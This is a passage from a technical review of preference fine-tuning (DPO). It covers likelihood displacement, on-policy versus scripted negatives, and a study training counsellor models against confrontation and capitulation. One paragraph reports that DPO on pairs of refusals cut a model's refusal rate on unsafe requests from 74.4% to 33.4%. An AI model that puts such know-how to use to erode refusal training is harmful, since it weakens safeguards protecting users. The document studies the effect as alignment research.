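Ren and Sutherland's measurements fit this account. During DPO, all the replies they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. To find where the probability went, they looked at the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen reply. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the replies the model was trained to imitate had risen only from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing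 concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could be why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected replies are no longer rare when DPO starts making them less likely. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model was preferred to one prepared in the usual way in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%.

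Developers should be careful about using this extra fine-tuning with scripted negatives. Ren and Sutherland expected it to help partly because the rejected replies in ordinary preference data are often reasonable answers. Scripted lectures are not reasonable answers, so fine-tuning on them would teach the counsellor to lecture and then rely on DPO to undo it.

### When the two replies are too similar

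Chosen replies can also lose probability because they resemble the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for any case where the loss falls but the chosen replies become less likely. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

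Their simplest experiments trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. Some of the largest increases in probability were for forms of "Yes".

This happens because a model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes most of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may favour words with the opposite meaning.

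For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

$H(y)$ is the sum of the model's internal states as it predicts each token of $y$. A high score means the model represents the two replies similarly. In DPO runs on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen replies lost more probability when the scores were higher. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen replies became more likely.

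The number of edits between the two replies didn't predict displacement, so minimally edited pairs, like the tutoring ones with the petrol tank, aren't necessarily a problem. But a developer can't tell from the text alone whether they are. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected reply was often longer than the chosen one, which is another reason to match lengths.

Displacement can be serious even when the policy generated both replies. Razin and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate two replies to each unsafe request, then used DPO to train the model to prefer refusals. The model already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of them both replies were refusals. After training, its refusal rate on the training requests had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop disappeared when they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or when they used human-labelled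 replies from a range of other models.

In this experiment, borrowed pairs were safer than on-policy ones. A scripted capitulation usually differs clearly from the good reply, which should reduce the risk of displacement, but it may also be very unlikely under the policy, which makes squeezing worse. Pairing two of the policy's own replies carries more risk of displacement and less of squeezing.

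### The 2024 argument for on-policy data

Developers were arguing about on-policy data before these effects were well understood. By 2024 they had several ways to train on preferences, and it wasn't clear whether they needed reinforcement learning, or whether DPO or even plain imitation would do. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared the methods by whether the policy writes new replies during training and whether the loss lowers the probability of some replies, which they call a *negative gradient*. PPO has both features, standard DPO has only the negative gradient, and fine-tuning on the chosen replies has neither.

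They tested the methods on small artificial problems and on language models trained with public preference data. In general, methods with either property did better than methods with neither, and the two properties had complementary benefits.

Their explanation is that imitation is *mode-covering*. It raises the probability of all the good replies in the data at once, so it is slow to move much probability to any of them. On-policy reinforcement learning and some methods with a negative gradient are *mode-seeking*: they quickly concentrate probability on a subset of the good replies. This is usually enough for a counsellor, which needs only one good reply to a client.

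Their advice depended on what the reference model already did. On-policy sampling helps when the reference model rarely writes the best replies, and a negative gradient helps when the preference data is also skewed away from that model. If the best replies are already likely, imitation may be enough. The four-reply counsellor fits the last case, since it gives a good reply 60% of the time before training and the upward push alone raises that to 94%.

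Tajwar and colleagues made a strong case for training models to make bad replies less likely, but they mostly compare training methods. DPO has a negative gradient whether its rejected replies come from a persona prompt or from the policy, so classifying methods by whether they have a negative gradient can't show which source is better.

### The best rejected replies in theory

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive a formula for the ideal source of rejected replies. They assume that the chosen replies are samples from the reference model and that the developer wants to reach a known target policy $\pi^*$. DPO then recovers the target if the rejected replies come from the distribution

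$$\pi_l(y) \propto \rho^*(y)^{-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\rho^*(y)$ is the target's probability for a reply divided by the reference model's. The formula starts with how often the reference model gives each reply, then increases the share of replies that the target gives less often than the reference model does and reduces the share of those it gives more often. This works because $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l$, the ratio of how often a reply appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected, is proportional to $\rho^*(y)^\beta$. The logarithm of that ratio is, up to a constant, the reward that DPO would assign to the reply under the target policy.

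Suppose the target for the four-reply counsellor makes each of its three faults ten times rarer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal rejected replies are about 64% lectures, 9% caving in, 27% good replies and 0.2% scripted ones. The faults appear in the same proportions to one another as in the policy's own replies, because the target reduces them all by the same factor.

Both the chosen and rejected replies in this scheme are unfiltered samples, so some rejected replies are good and 35% of the chosen ones are lectures. The policy learns from the difference in how often each kind of reply appears on the two sides. How bad a reply is therefore matters only through how much the target should change its probability, and the formula doesn't simply favour very bad negatives or subtle ones.

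The assumptions require every possible reply to have some probability under each policy, and the dataset to be large enough to cover them all. A counselling dataset with a few thousand pairs is far too small for that. Its chosen replies also come from therapists or a model given a carefully written prompt, not from the unmodified reference model, although developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen replies first, which brings its outputs closer to them. A developer who could write down $\pi^*$ exactly would also have little need for preference data.

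Won and colleagues confirmed the result in an artificial problem where they knew both policies and could sample from the ideal distribution. For real data, the formula is best treated as a guide. It suggests using the policy's own failures as negative examples, in roughly the proportions that need correcting, and giving little weight to faults the policy almost never commits.

They also explain likelihood displacement differently from Ren and Sutherland. They argue that DPO flattens the distribution when the policy has to learn something that applies to many different replies, as in general instruction-following. The chosen replies then lose probability to many alternatives instead of to the single most likely one. Which of the two happens may depend on the dataset.

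### Why the data source doesn't settle the matter

Wang, Wang and colleagues question how far the squeezing effect, which describes a single update, can explain a whole training run (*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They measured whether the upward and downward pushes each moved a model towards the replies it ended up giving.

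They first trained a model and recorded its final replies to prompts outside the training set. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, the gradient that would make those replies more likely. If this gradient pointed in a similar direction to one of the pushes, that push was moving the model towards its eventual behaviour.

With standard DPO on fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, the upward push on preferred replies accounted for most of the effect on new prompts from the same dataset, and the downward push on rejected replies had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward push contributed more early in training, while the downward push worked against the final replies. Later in training, this pattern reversed. This suggests one way negative examples might affect conversations unlike those in the training data.

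A push that works against the final replies can still help. Removing the downward push early in training, or the upward push late in training, reduced the share of comparisons the trained model won.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with on-policy data. Before each of 240 updates, Qwen3-1.7B wrote two new replies to each of 128 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The same swap appeared, with the downward push moving the model towards its final replies by step 120 and the upward push moving it away from them at step 150. PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning method, also used on-policy data, but their downward push moved the model away from its final replies throughout.

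So the effect of the negative updates doesn't depend only on whether the data is on-policy or off-policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training objective and the type of feedback may matter more. The on-policy DPO result comes from one training run, and none of these experiments used scripted faults. The final replies are what each model ended up writing, whether good or bad.

A developer can use this finding without changing the data by weighting the upward push more early in training and the downward push more later. For Qwen3-1.7B, a judge preferred replies from ordinary DPO to those of the fine-tuned starting model 72% of the time. Several schedules of this kind raised that rate to between 84% and 88%. These win rates measure general quality, not how often a particular fault appears.

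## A counselling study that built both kinds of negatives

Chen and colleagues first used DPO to train a counsellor model with scripted failures as the only negatives, and its replies showed no clear change. The replies did change once they added the model's own failures to the training data. They conclude that only a model's own failures (on-policy negatives) affect what it writes. This fits the gradient argument that suppressing a reply the model never gives frees almost no probability for other replies. But the later runs also trained for longer and at a higher learning rate, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

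### Staged sessions and five sources of replies

The clients in the study come from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcribed counselling sessions. These are demonstrations that practitioners and health organizations posted on YouTube and Vimeo, not real treatment. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) classified 110 sessions as good motivational interviewing and 23 as bad, based on the videos' titles, descriptions and narration. Ten experienced practitioners then labelled the sessions line by line. One of their labels, *sustain talk*, marks lines where a client argues for keeping things as they are.

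Chen and colleagues cut the transcripts off just after a client's sustain talk and used the conversation up to that point as a context for the counsellor to answer. They required at least half of the annotators to agree on the label, but this had little effect because a single practitioner had labelled 126 of the 133 transcripts. This gave 452 contexts, 298 for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing. The three sets have no topics in common, so the test measures whether training carries over to new topics.

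It is less certain that the results would carry over to real clients. Six of the practitioners answered AnnoMI's follow-up survey. Five at least somewhat agreed that the therapists' lines resembled real sessions, and four said the same of the clients' lines.

For these contexts, Chen and colleagues collected replies from five sources:

- the therapist's actual next line, available for 389 contexts from good sessions
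- good replies by a model with instructions in motivational interviewing
- scripted capitulations
- scripted confrontations
- the policy's own replies under the ordinary counsellor prompt.

Adding the last source increased the pool from 3,101 replies to 4,909. The 1,808 new replies consist of four from Qwen3-8B, the study's main policy, for each of the 452 contexts.

A judge model scored every reply for goal persistence and relational attunement. Chosen replies had to score at least 2 out of 3 on both. All the training sets drew on the same pool of chosen replies but differed in which failure the rejected replies showed.

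### Judges, human coders and an acted test

The two scales are based on Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity, an established coding system for human counsellors. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* describes its four main ratings. The two technical ratings cover how well the counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for change and softens the client's arguments against it. The two relational ratings are partnership and empathy. Goal persistence is roughly a technical measure, and attunement is roughly a relational one.

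*Long-term effects of motivational interviewing vs. traditional counseling on dog owners’ adherence* lists ten specific behaviours that coders using the system also count. Two of them, persuasion and confrontation, go against the method, but giving in to the client is not among the ten. Established practice therefore provides less support for treating giving in as a fault than for treating confrontation as one, which may be one reason why people found persistence hard to score.

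Chen and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with a judge from a third model family, separate from the ones that wrote and labelled the replies. If the same model did the labelling and the evaluation, a policy could learn that model's quirks in training and score well because of them. As a further check, they relabelled Qwen3's training data with a different judge and got almost the same results.

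The trained policy and the starting model each answered the 142 test contexts. A judge saw each pair of replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and decided separately which reply better maintained the session's goal and which better respected the client's autonomy. A tie counts as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means no overall change.

Chen and colleagues compared replies in pairs because Qwen3-8B already averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence before training. That left little room for the score to improve, but a judge can still prefer one of two replies that both score 3.

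Three people with two years of counselling training checked the judge by scoring 96 replies themselves. Their agreement on goal persistence was barely above chance, with an average weighted kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.42 for attunement. Much of the disagreement on persistence came from one coder, who gave high scores to pushy replies. The other two reached 0.65 with each other. The judge's agreement with the median of the three coders' scores was 0.38 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement.

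The coders also compared 50 pairs of replies. When most of them preferred the same reply, the judge agreed 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. This is more reassuring, since the study's main results are also comparisons. Random errors by the judge would pull win rates towards 0.5 and hide real effects. A consistent bias, such as mistaking gentleness for a lack of direction, could produce a false effect.

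The judge also scored therapists' replies to sustain talk in AnnoMI. Attunement averaged 1.56 in good sessions and 0.49 in bad ones, so the judge's scores match the labels. However, a therapist in a video titled as a bad example is acting the part of a flawed counsellor, much as a model does under a persona prompt. The test therefore shows that the judge can recognise acted failures, which may be more obvious than those a model makes without such a prompt.

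### How the models failed before training

The failure profiles come from replies sampled at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that leaves considerable randomness in the choice of words.

| Starting model | Confrontation | Capitulation | Collapse | Good | Replies sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 51.5% | 1,808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 30.6% | 235 |
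| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 54.7% | 1,797 |

All three models confronted clients far more often than they gave in. Counsellors in staged bad sessions tend to respond similarly. In AnnoMI's bad sessions, therapists answered 54% of sustain talk with information, advice or other input of their own, whereas therapists in good sessions most often reflected what the client had said.

However, the profiles don't describe the replies in the evaluation, where Chen and colleagues turned off the randomness so that each model always chose its most likely next token. With this setting, 85.2% of Qwen3-8B's replies to the test contexts were good. Many of the failures used as on-policy negatives therefore seem to be replies that the model gives only some of the time. A policy could learn to give them less often without changing its most likely reply, and the evaluation wouldn't detect the improvement.

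### Less lecturing, but less direction too

These are the win rates for Qwen3-8B against its starting version. The win rate for rejecting only confrontation is the average of three runs with different random seeds, and the others come from single runs.

| What changed | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: DPO against scripted confrontation | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Pilot: DPO against scripted capitulation | 0.48 | 0.50 |
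| Final settings: DPO against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Final settings: DPO against both equally | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Final settings: DPO against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen replies only | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| One extra sentence in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training against confrontation made the counsellor more attuned but less persistent. Persistence also fell in the other two models, with win rates of 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it fell in all nine runs. The gain in attunement was less consistent. Llama's win rate was 0.55, but Qwen2.5's was 0.51, which is indistinguishable from no change.

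For example, before training, Qwen3-8B told the client who had five or six beers that this "can still be binge drinking" and asked how he felt about that. After training, it called his remark a good point and agreed that what matters is how the drinking happens, not the total. The judge lowered the persistence score only from 3 to 2. Under the study's rubric, the new reply arguably deserves a 0 because it treats the client's excuse as correct.

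This is *overcorrection*, because training against one fault moved the counsellor towards the opposite one. In another conversation, the same training raised the attunement score from 1 to 3. When a student client said his behaviour was normal at university, the untrained model asked whether he had thought about his health, relationships or schoolwork. The trained model told him it was fine not to be concerned and that it was good they were talking about it.

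Qwen3's wording changed too. The share of its replies containing a directive phrase such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%, while the share containing a phrase that concedes a point or gives permission rose only from 9.9% to 11.3%. The counsellor became less persistent mainly by pushing less often rather than by conceding more, and some of the pushes it dropped had kept the conversation on the client's goal.

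Llama's replies became shorter, and more of them began by reflecting the client's position. Phrases such as "it sounds like" appeared in 66.2% of its replies, up from 54.2%. Qwen2.5's wording barely changed. This counts against the claim that a model's failure profile determines how much training changes it. Qwen2.5 confronted clients most often and had the largest set of confrontation pairs (700), yet its attunement didn't improve. Persistence fell by about the same amount in all three models, although their confrontation rates ranged from 24% to 60%.

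When Chen and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, Qwen3's persistence win rate fell to 0.26 and its attunement rose to 0.73. Mixing capitulations into the rejected replies reduced both the loss of persistence and the gain in attunement.

The prompt-only result suggests that this trade-off isn't inherent in counselling. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to the untrained model's prompt, asking it to reflect the client's position and respect his autonomy without arguing, "while keeping the session's direction open". Attunement rose to 0.81, far above the DPO runs at the same $\beta$. Developers should try adding such a sentence before they train a model.

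It is less clear that the sentence avoided the loss of persistence. The prompt-only win rate of 0.45 isn't significantly below 0.5, but its confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.53, which includes the DPO policy's 0.40. The comparison also favours the prompt, because the prompt covers both qualities while the DPO training penalized only one failure.

The chosen replies may also have caused some of the loss. Fine-tuning on them alone, without any negatives, lowered persistence to 0.35. The starting model already scored close to 3 for persistence, while a chosen reply needed only a 2, so imitating the chosen replies could make the model less persistent. DPO could have the same effect because it also makes the chosen replies more likely. A lecture also often scores 3 for persistence, so some confrontation pairs may have taught the policy to prefer a reply with less direction. Pairing only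 replies with equal persistence scores would prevent that.

The study's absolute scores improved even less than its win rates. In one set of Qwen3 runs, the share of good replies rose from 85.2% to 85.9% after training against confrontation, a gain of one reply out of 142. Training against capitulation raised it to 86.6%, a gain of two replies over the same baseline. The on-policy training changed which of two replies a judge preferred, but there is little sign that it made outright failures rarer. A more direct test would sample the trained model at a temperature of 0.9 and count its confrontations again.

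### Two explanations for the same pilot

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B learned to rank most of the pairs correctly, with a reward accuracy near 0.8 in training. After training, its win rates against scripted confrontation were 0.482 for persistence and 0.542 for attunement. Chen and colleagues give different explanations for these win rates in two parts of their appendix.

The researchers give two explanations for why the pilot changed nothing. They say in their discussion of negatives that DPO was suppressing replies the model already avoided, and in their account of the training settings that the update was too small. The pilot made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the final runs made three passes at 1 × 10⁻⁵.

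If the number of pairs was similar, the final runs had about six times as much training, counting both the extra passes and the larger steps. Each run trained an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, and left the original model frozen. Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of about 1 × 10⁻⁵ for adapters, twice the pilot's, so the second explanation is plausible. The third change, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, can't explain why the pilot had so little effect, because a lower $\beta$ gives the policy more freedom to change.

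The high reward accuracy is consistent with both explanations. Even a tiny positive margin counts as correct, so a very short training run could reach 80% accuracy without changing the probabilities enough to affect the replies.

The direction of the pilot's results also fits a small update. Persistence was slightly below 0.5 and attunement slightly above it, the same directions as in the final runs against confrontation. Persistence moved about a fifth as far as in those runs, and attunement about two fifths as far. Chance could also produce this pattern.

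With 142 test contexts, the difference between the pilot and the final runs could plausibly be due to chance. The pilot's persistence win rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.56. The three final runs scored 0.380, 0.394 and 0.426, and their intervals all overlap the pilot's. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but the gap between the pilot and the average of the final runs is only roughly 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the contexts cover only nine topics and several can come from the same session.

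The final runs differ significantly from 0.5 and the pilot doesn't, but this doesn't establish that the final runs differ from the pilot. A post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, is about this common mistake.

The scoring rubric may have been a third difference. Chen and colleagues tested the first, less reliable version of their persistence scale before adding on-policy replies to the pool. If they also used that version to sort the pilot's pairs, some of the pilot's labels were probably less accurate.

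### The capitulation set was probably mostly scripted

Chen and colleagues write that they used only on-policy negatives after the pilot. But Qwen3 didn't capitulate often enough to fill its set of 499 capitulation pairs without repeats. At a rate of 8.5%, its 1,808 sampled replies include about 154 capitulations, of which about 100 would be in training contexts. Each of those would have to appear in about five pairs.

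Llama produced about 129 capitulations, not many fewer than Qwen3. Chen and colleagues built Llama's capitulation set from those alone, and it has only 47 pairs. At a similar yield, Qwen3's capitulations would give about 56 pairs.

The examples in the study also suggest that the rest were scripted. In one capitulation pair, a client enjoys his morning coffee, and the rejected reply tells him there is nothing wrong with that. Chen and colleagues say these models almost never write such a reply on their own. They describe the rejected reply in another such pair as synthetic.

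So the study probably does include a run at the final settings in which most of the negatives were scripted. That run's win rates were 0.52 for persistence and 0.53 for attunement, and neither was a significant change. This gives some support to the claim that scripted negatives don't work, because the small update can't explain the lack of change in this run.

But the run tested a fault that Qwen3 rarely commits, so eliminating every capitulation would have changed few of the test replies. On-policy capitulations might have worked no better than scripted ones. So the result can't show whether scripted lectures would help a model that lectures in a third of its sampled replies.

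The training seems to have changed many of the model's replies without making them consistently better or worse on either scale. In the persistence comparisons, the judge preferred the trained model's reply 53 times and the starting model's 48 times, with 41 ties. There would probably have been many more ties if most of the replies had stayed the same.

The capitulation runs on the other two models are even less informative. Qwen2.5's set had 20 pairs and Llama's had 47, so with 16 pairs in each batch, three passes gave at most six updates for Qwen2.5 and nine for Llama. About two thirds of the persistence comparisons were ties, as expected from models that had barely changed. Chen and colleagues caution against treating these runs as well-powered null results.

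Even so, Llama became slightly less persistent, with 17 wins and 36 losses. Training against capitulation should have made it more persistent. The chosen replies may be the cause, since fine-tuning on them alone also made Qwen3 less persistent.

The confrontation set may also have mixed scripted and on-policy negatives. Qwen3's samples should include about 415 confrontations in training contexts, but the set has 527 pairs. Some on-policy replies may have appeared in more than one pair, or scripted ones may have made up the difference. Chen and colleagues print one confrontation pair, and its rejected reply contains "You need to", one of the sample phrases in the persona prompt. If scripted lectures were still in the set, the final runs show that behaviour changed when on-policy negatives were added, but not that the scripted ones contributed nothing.

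A cleaner test would train Qwen3-8B against scripted confrontations alone and against its own confrontations alone, with the same contexts, chosen replies and number of pairs. Running both versions at the pilot's settings and at the final ones would separate the effect of the negatives from that of the larger update. The test would also need several random seeds and more than 142 test contexts, because the gap between the pilot and the final runs was only 0.08. It would be inexpensive, since a training run takes less than an hour on one GPU and Chen and colleagues released all 4,909 replies and every training set.

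## Other experiments on whether borrowed negatives change a model's own behaviour

The counselling study changed both the source of its negatives and the amount of training. Some other experiments come closer to changing only the source, but most of them measure general quality, such as scores on maths and knowledge tests, rather than how often a model commits a particular fault. This probably explains much of their disagreement, because borrowed replies can raise a model's average quality without making its most common mistake less frequent.

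### Own pairs against another model's

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found that a model gained more from its own pairs of chosen and rejected replies than from another model's. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into six other languages. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring reply became the chosen one. The rejected one was the reply whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, so it was poor but not necessarily the worst.

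They then repeated the procedure with replies from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, and again trained EuroLLM-9B on the pairs. The prompts, reward model and training settings stayed the same. The table shows how many points EuroLLM-9B gained or lost on EuroEval, a collection of language, knowledge and reasoning tests, after training on all seven languages together.

| Who wrote the pairs | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
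|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| aya-3B | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The model's own pairs did better than aya-3B's in five of the seven languages, but the average gains were only 0.4 points with its own pairs and 0.2 with aya-3B's. The gap was wider in some of the runs that trained on a single language. In Italian, for example, the model's own pairs gave a gain of 3.6 points and aya-3B's gave a loss of 0.5. But the Italian score comes from only three datasets, and the 3.6-point gain became a 1.3-point loss when training included the other languages.

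Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from who wrote the data, not from its quality, but their experiment doesn't establish this. aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so its best replies are probably worse. The researchers also sampled it at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. At such a low temperature, a model's 64 replies to a prompt tend to be very similar, so the chosen and rejected replies differ less.

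The results for aya-3B suggest the same thing. Training it on its own pairs raised its EuroEval score by at most 0.6 points in any language. Although those pairs were on-policy for aya-3B, they helped it less than they helped EuroLLM-9B in Danish. They may have been weaker pairs for this kind of test, whichever model trained on them.

The experiment also doesn't test a scripted persona, because nobody asked aya-3B to show a fault. Aya-3B wrote both the preferred and the rejected reply in each pair, so the results can't show whether its rejected replies did any harm.

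### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from preference pairs in which the model being trained wrote neither reply. The starting model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had so far been trained only by imitation. In its developers' recipe for preference data, several strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000.

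Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen2.5-3B write every chosen reply and Qwen2.5-1.5B write every rejected one, with no judge. The policy's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original preference data. A pair of Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters gave a smaller improvement, to 61.1.

Benchmark scores come from answers the policy writes itself, so this is strong evidence that borrowed pairs can change a model's own output. It doesn't show that they work as well as on-policy pairs, because the original preference data also relied heavily on other models.

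A smaller experiment in the same paper borrows only the negatives, which makes it closer to using a persona prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
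| DPO, own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |

The 8B model had written the chosen answers itself, so they couldn't teach it anything new, and the gain most likely came from the contrast with the borrowed negatives. But the gain is only 0.4 points, and the score on one of the eight benchmarks fell by 1.3. The two models also belong to the same family, so the 3B model's mistakes may have been ones that the 8B model sometimes makes too. A scripted lecturer is not related to the policy in this way.

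Geng and colleagues also tested how large the difference in quality between the two replies has to be. They built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score rose as the gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Most scripted faults probably exceed that gap easily, so a developer who wants to improve general quality has little reason to make a scripted reply as bad as possible.

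Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In each, the largest Qwen model wrote the chosen replies and another strong model wrote the rejected ones. Both kinds of reply became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour. Rejected replies can therefore harm the policy if they are better than what it would have written.

### Bad negatives and on-policy negatives

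*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the chosen and rejected replies separately, starting from the same Tülu model. Its larger dataset has 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, with five replies to each. A reward model ranked the replies from best to worst. The scores below are length-corrected results from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a policy's replies with those of a fixed opponent.

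| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected reply moved the score by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen reply moved it by 10.7. The researchers conclude that the quality of the chosen reply matters most. This supports borrowed negatives only indirectly, because the experiment varied how bad the rejected replies were but not how closely they resembled the policy's own.

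Another experiment in the paper does vary the source of the rejected replies. The researchers sampled some of them from the policy, so that on-policy data made up 10% of the total. The average quality of the chosen replies didn't change, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. That gain is larger than the whole effect of changing how bad the rejected replies were. A 20% share did no better than 10%, and with low-quality chosen replies the gain shrank to about 2 points. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points.

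Sampling from the policy also isn't enough if nobody checks the samples. In a further test, the researchers kept the best replies as the chosen ones and drew each rejected reply from the policy as it trained, whether it was good or bad. The policy scored 37.6, not far above the 35.8 it reached by just imitating the chosen replies. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1:

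$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

If training pushes down every reply in proportion to how often the policy writes it, the pushes cancel on average. When $\beta$ is small, DPO weights every pair nearly equally, so only the upward push on the chosen replies is left. The downward pushes no longer cancel when training rejects only the lectures. An on-policy negative is therefore useful because it is a failure, and a developer who doesn't separate the failures from the other replies loses most of the benefit.

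### How average quality can rise while a fault survives

General quality improves if the policy gets better in almost any way. Removing one fault requires a change in the particular replies that show it. The difference is visible in the formula that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, when the chosen replies come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$:

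$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In this example, the counsellor has four possible replies (good, lecturing, caving in and scripted) and lectures 35% of the time before training. $\beta$ is 1, and 97% of the chosen replies are good, with 1% of each other kind. The table compares two sets of rejected replies.

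| Rejected replies | Good replies after training | Lectures after training |
|---|---|---|
| 87% lectures, 11% caving in, 1% good, 1% scripted | 99.98% | 0.007% |
| 97% scripted, 1% of each other kind | 99.3% | 0.6% |

A test of general quality would barely distinguish the two policies, yet the one trained on scripted negatives lectures more than 80 times as often. Even that policy lectures far less than it did before training, because almost all the chosen replies were good. The formula assumes unlimited data and a fully minimised loss, so real training would stop well short of these figures. But the calculation shows how a study of average quality could find that rejected replies have little effect, even when they greatly change how often one fault occurs.

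Geng and colleagues' theory leads to a similar conclusion by another route. They analyse a simple linear classifier, the student, that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the student, the preferred teacher and the rejected teacher. If each classifier's direction has length 1, the part of it perpendicular to the correct direction represents its errors. Call these parts $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$. The student's cosine then starts to rise at a rate proportional to

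$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$$

The term $(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$ depends on how much better one teacher is than the other. The remaining term depends on whether the teachers make the same errors as the student. Unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so the remaining term is usually close to zero. Almost any pair of teachers can therefore improve the student, even when both are worse than the student.

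The student improves in this case because training strengthens the correct part of its direction, which then outweighs its original errors. The errors themselves stay about the same size. Training shrinks them directly only if the rejected teacher shares them, which makes $e_0\cdot e_r$ positive and $\kappa$ larger.

For example, let $\alpha_0$ be 0.8, $\alpha_c$ 0.6 and $\alpha_r$ 0.5. With unrelated errors, $\kappa$ is 0.036. If the rejected teacher's errors have a cosine of 0.5 with the student's, and the preferred teacher's remain unrelated, $\kappa$ rises nearly sevenfold, to about 0.24. Geng and colleagues emphasise the danger of the opposite case, in which the preferred teacher shares the student's errors and reinforces them. A language model isn't a linear classifier, so this calculation can't give a figure for real training, but it suggests why a rejected teacher that resembles the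 student might be valuable for correcting a specific error even if general improvement doesn't require one.

### A narrow habit that constructed pairs did change

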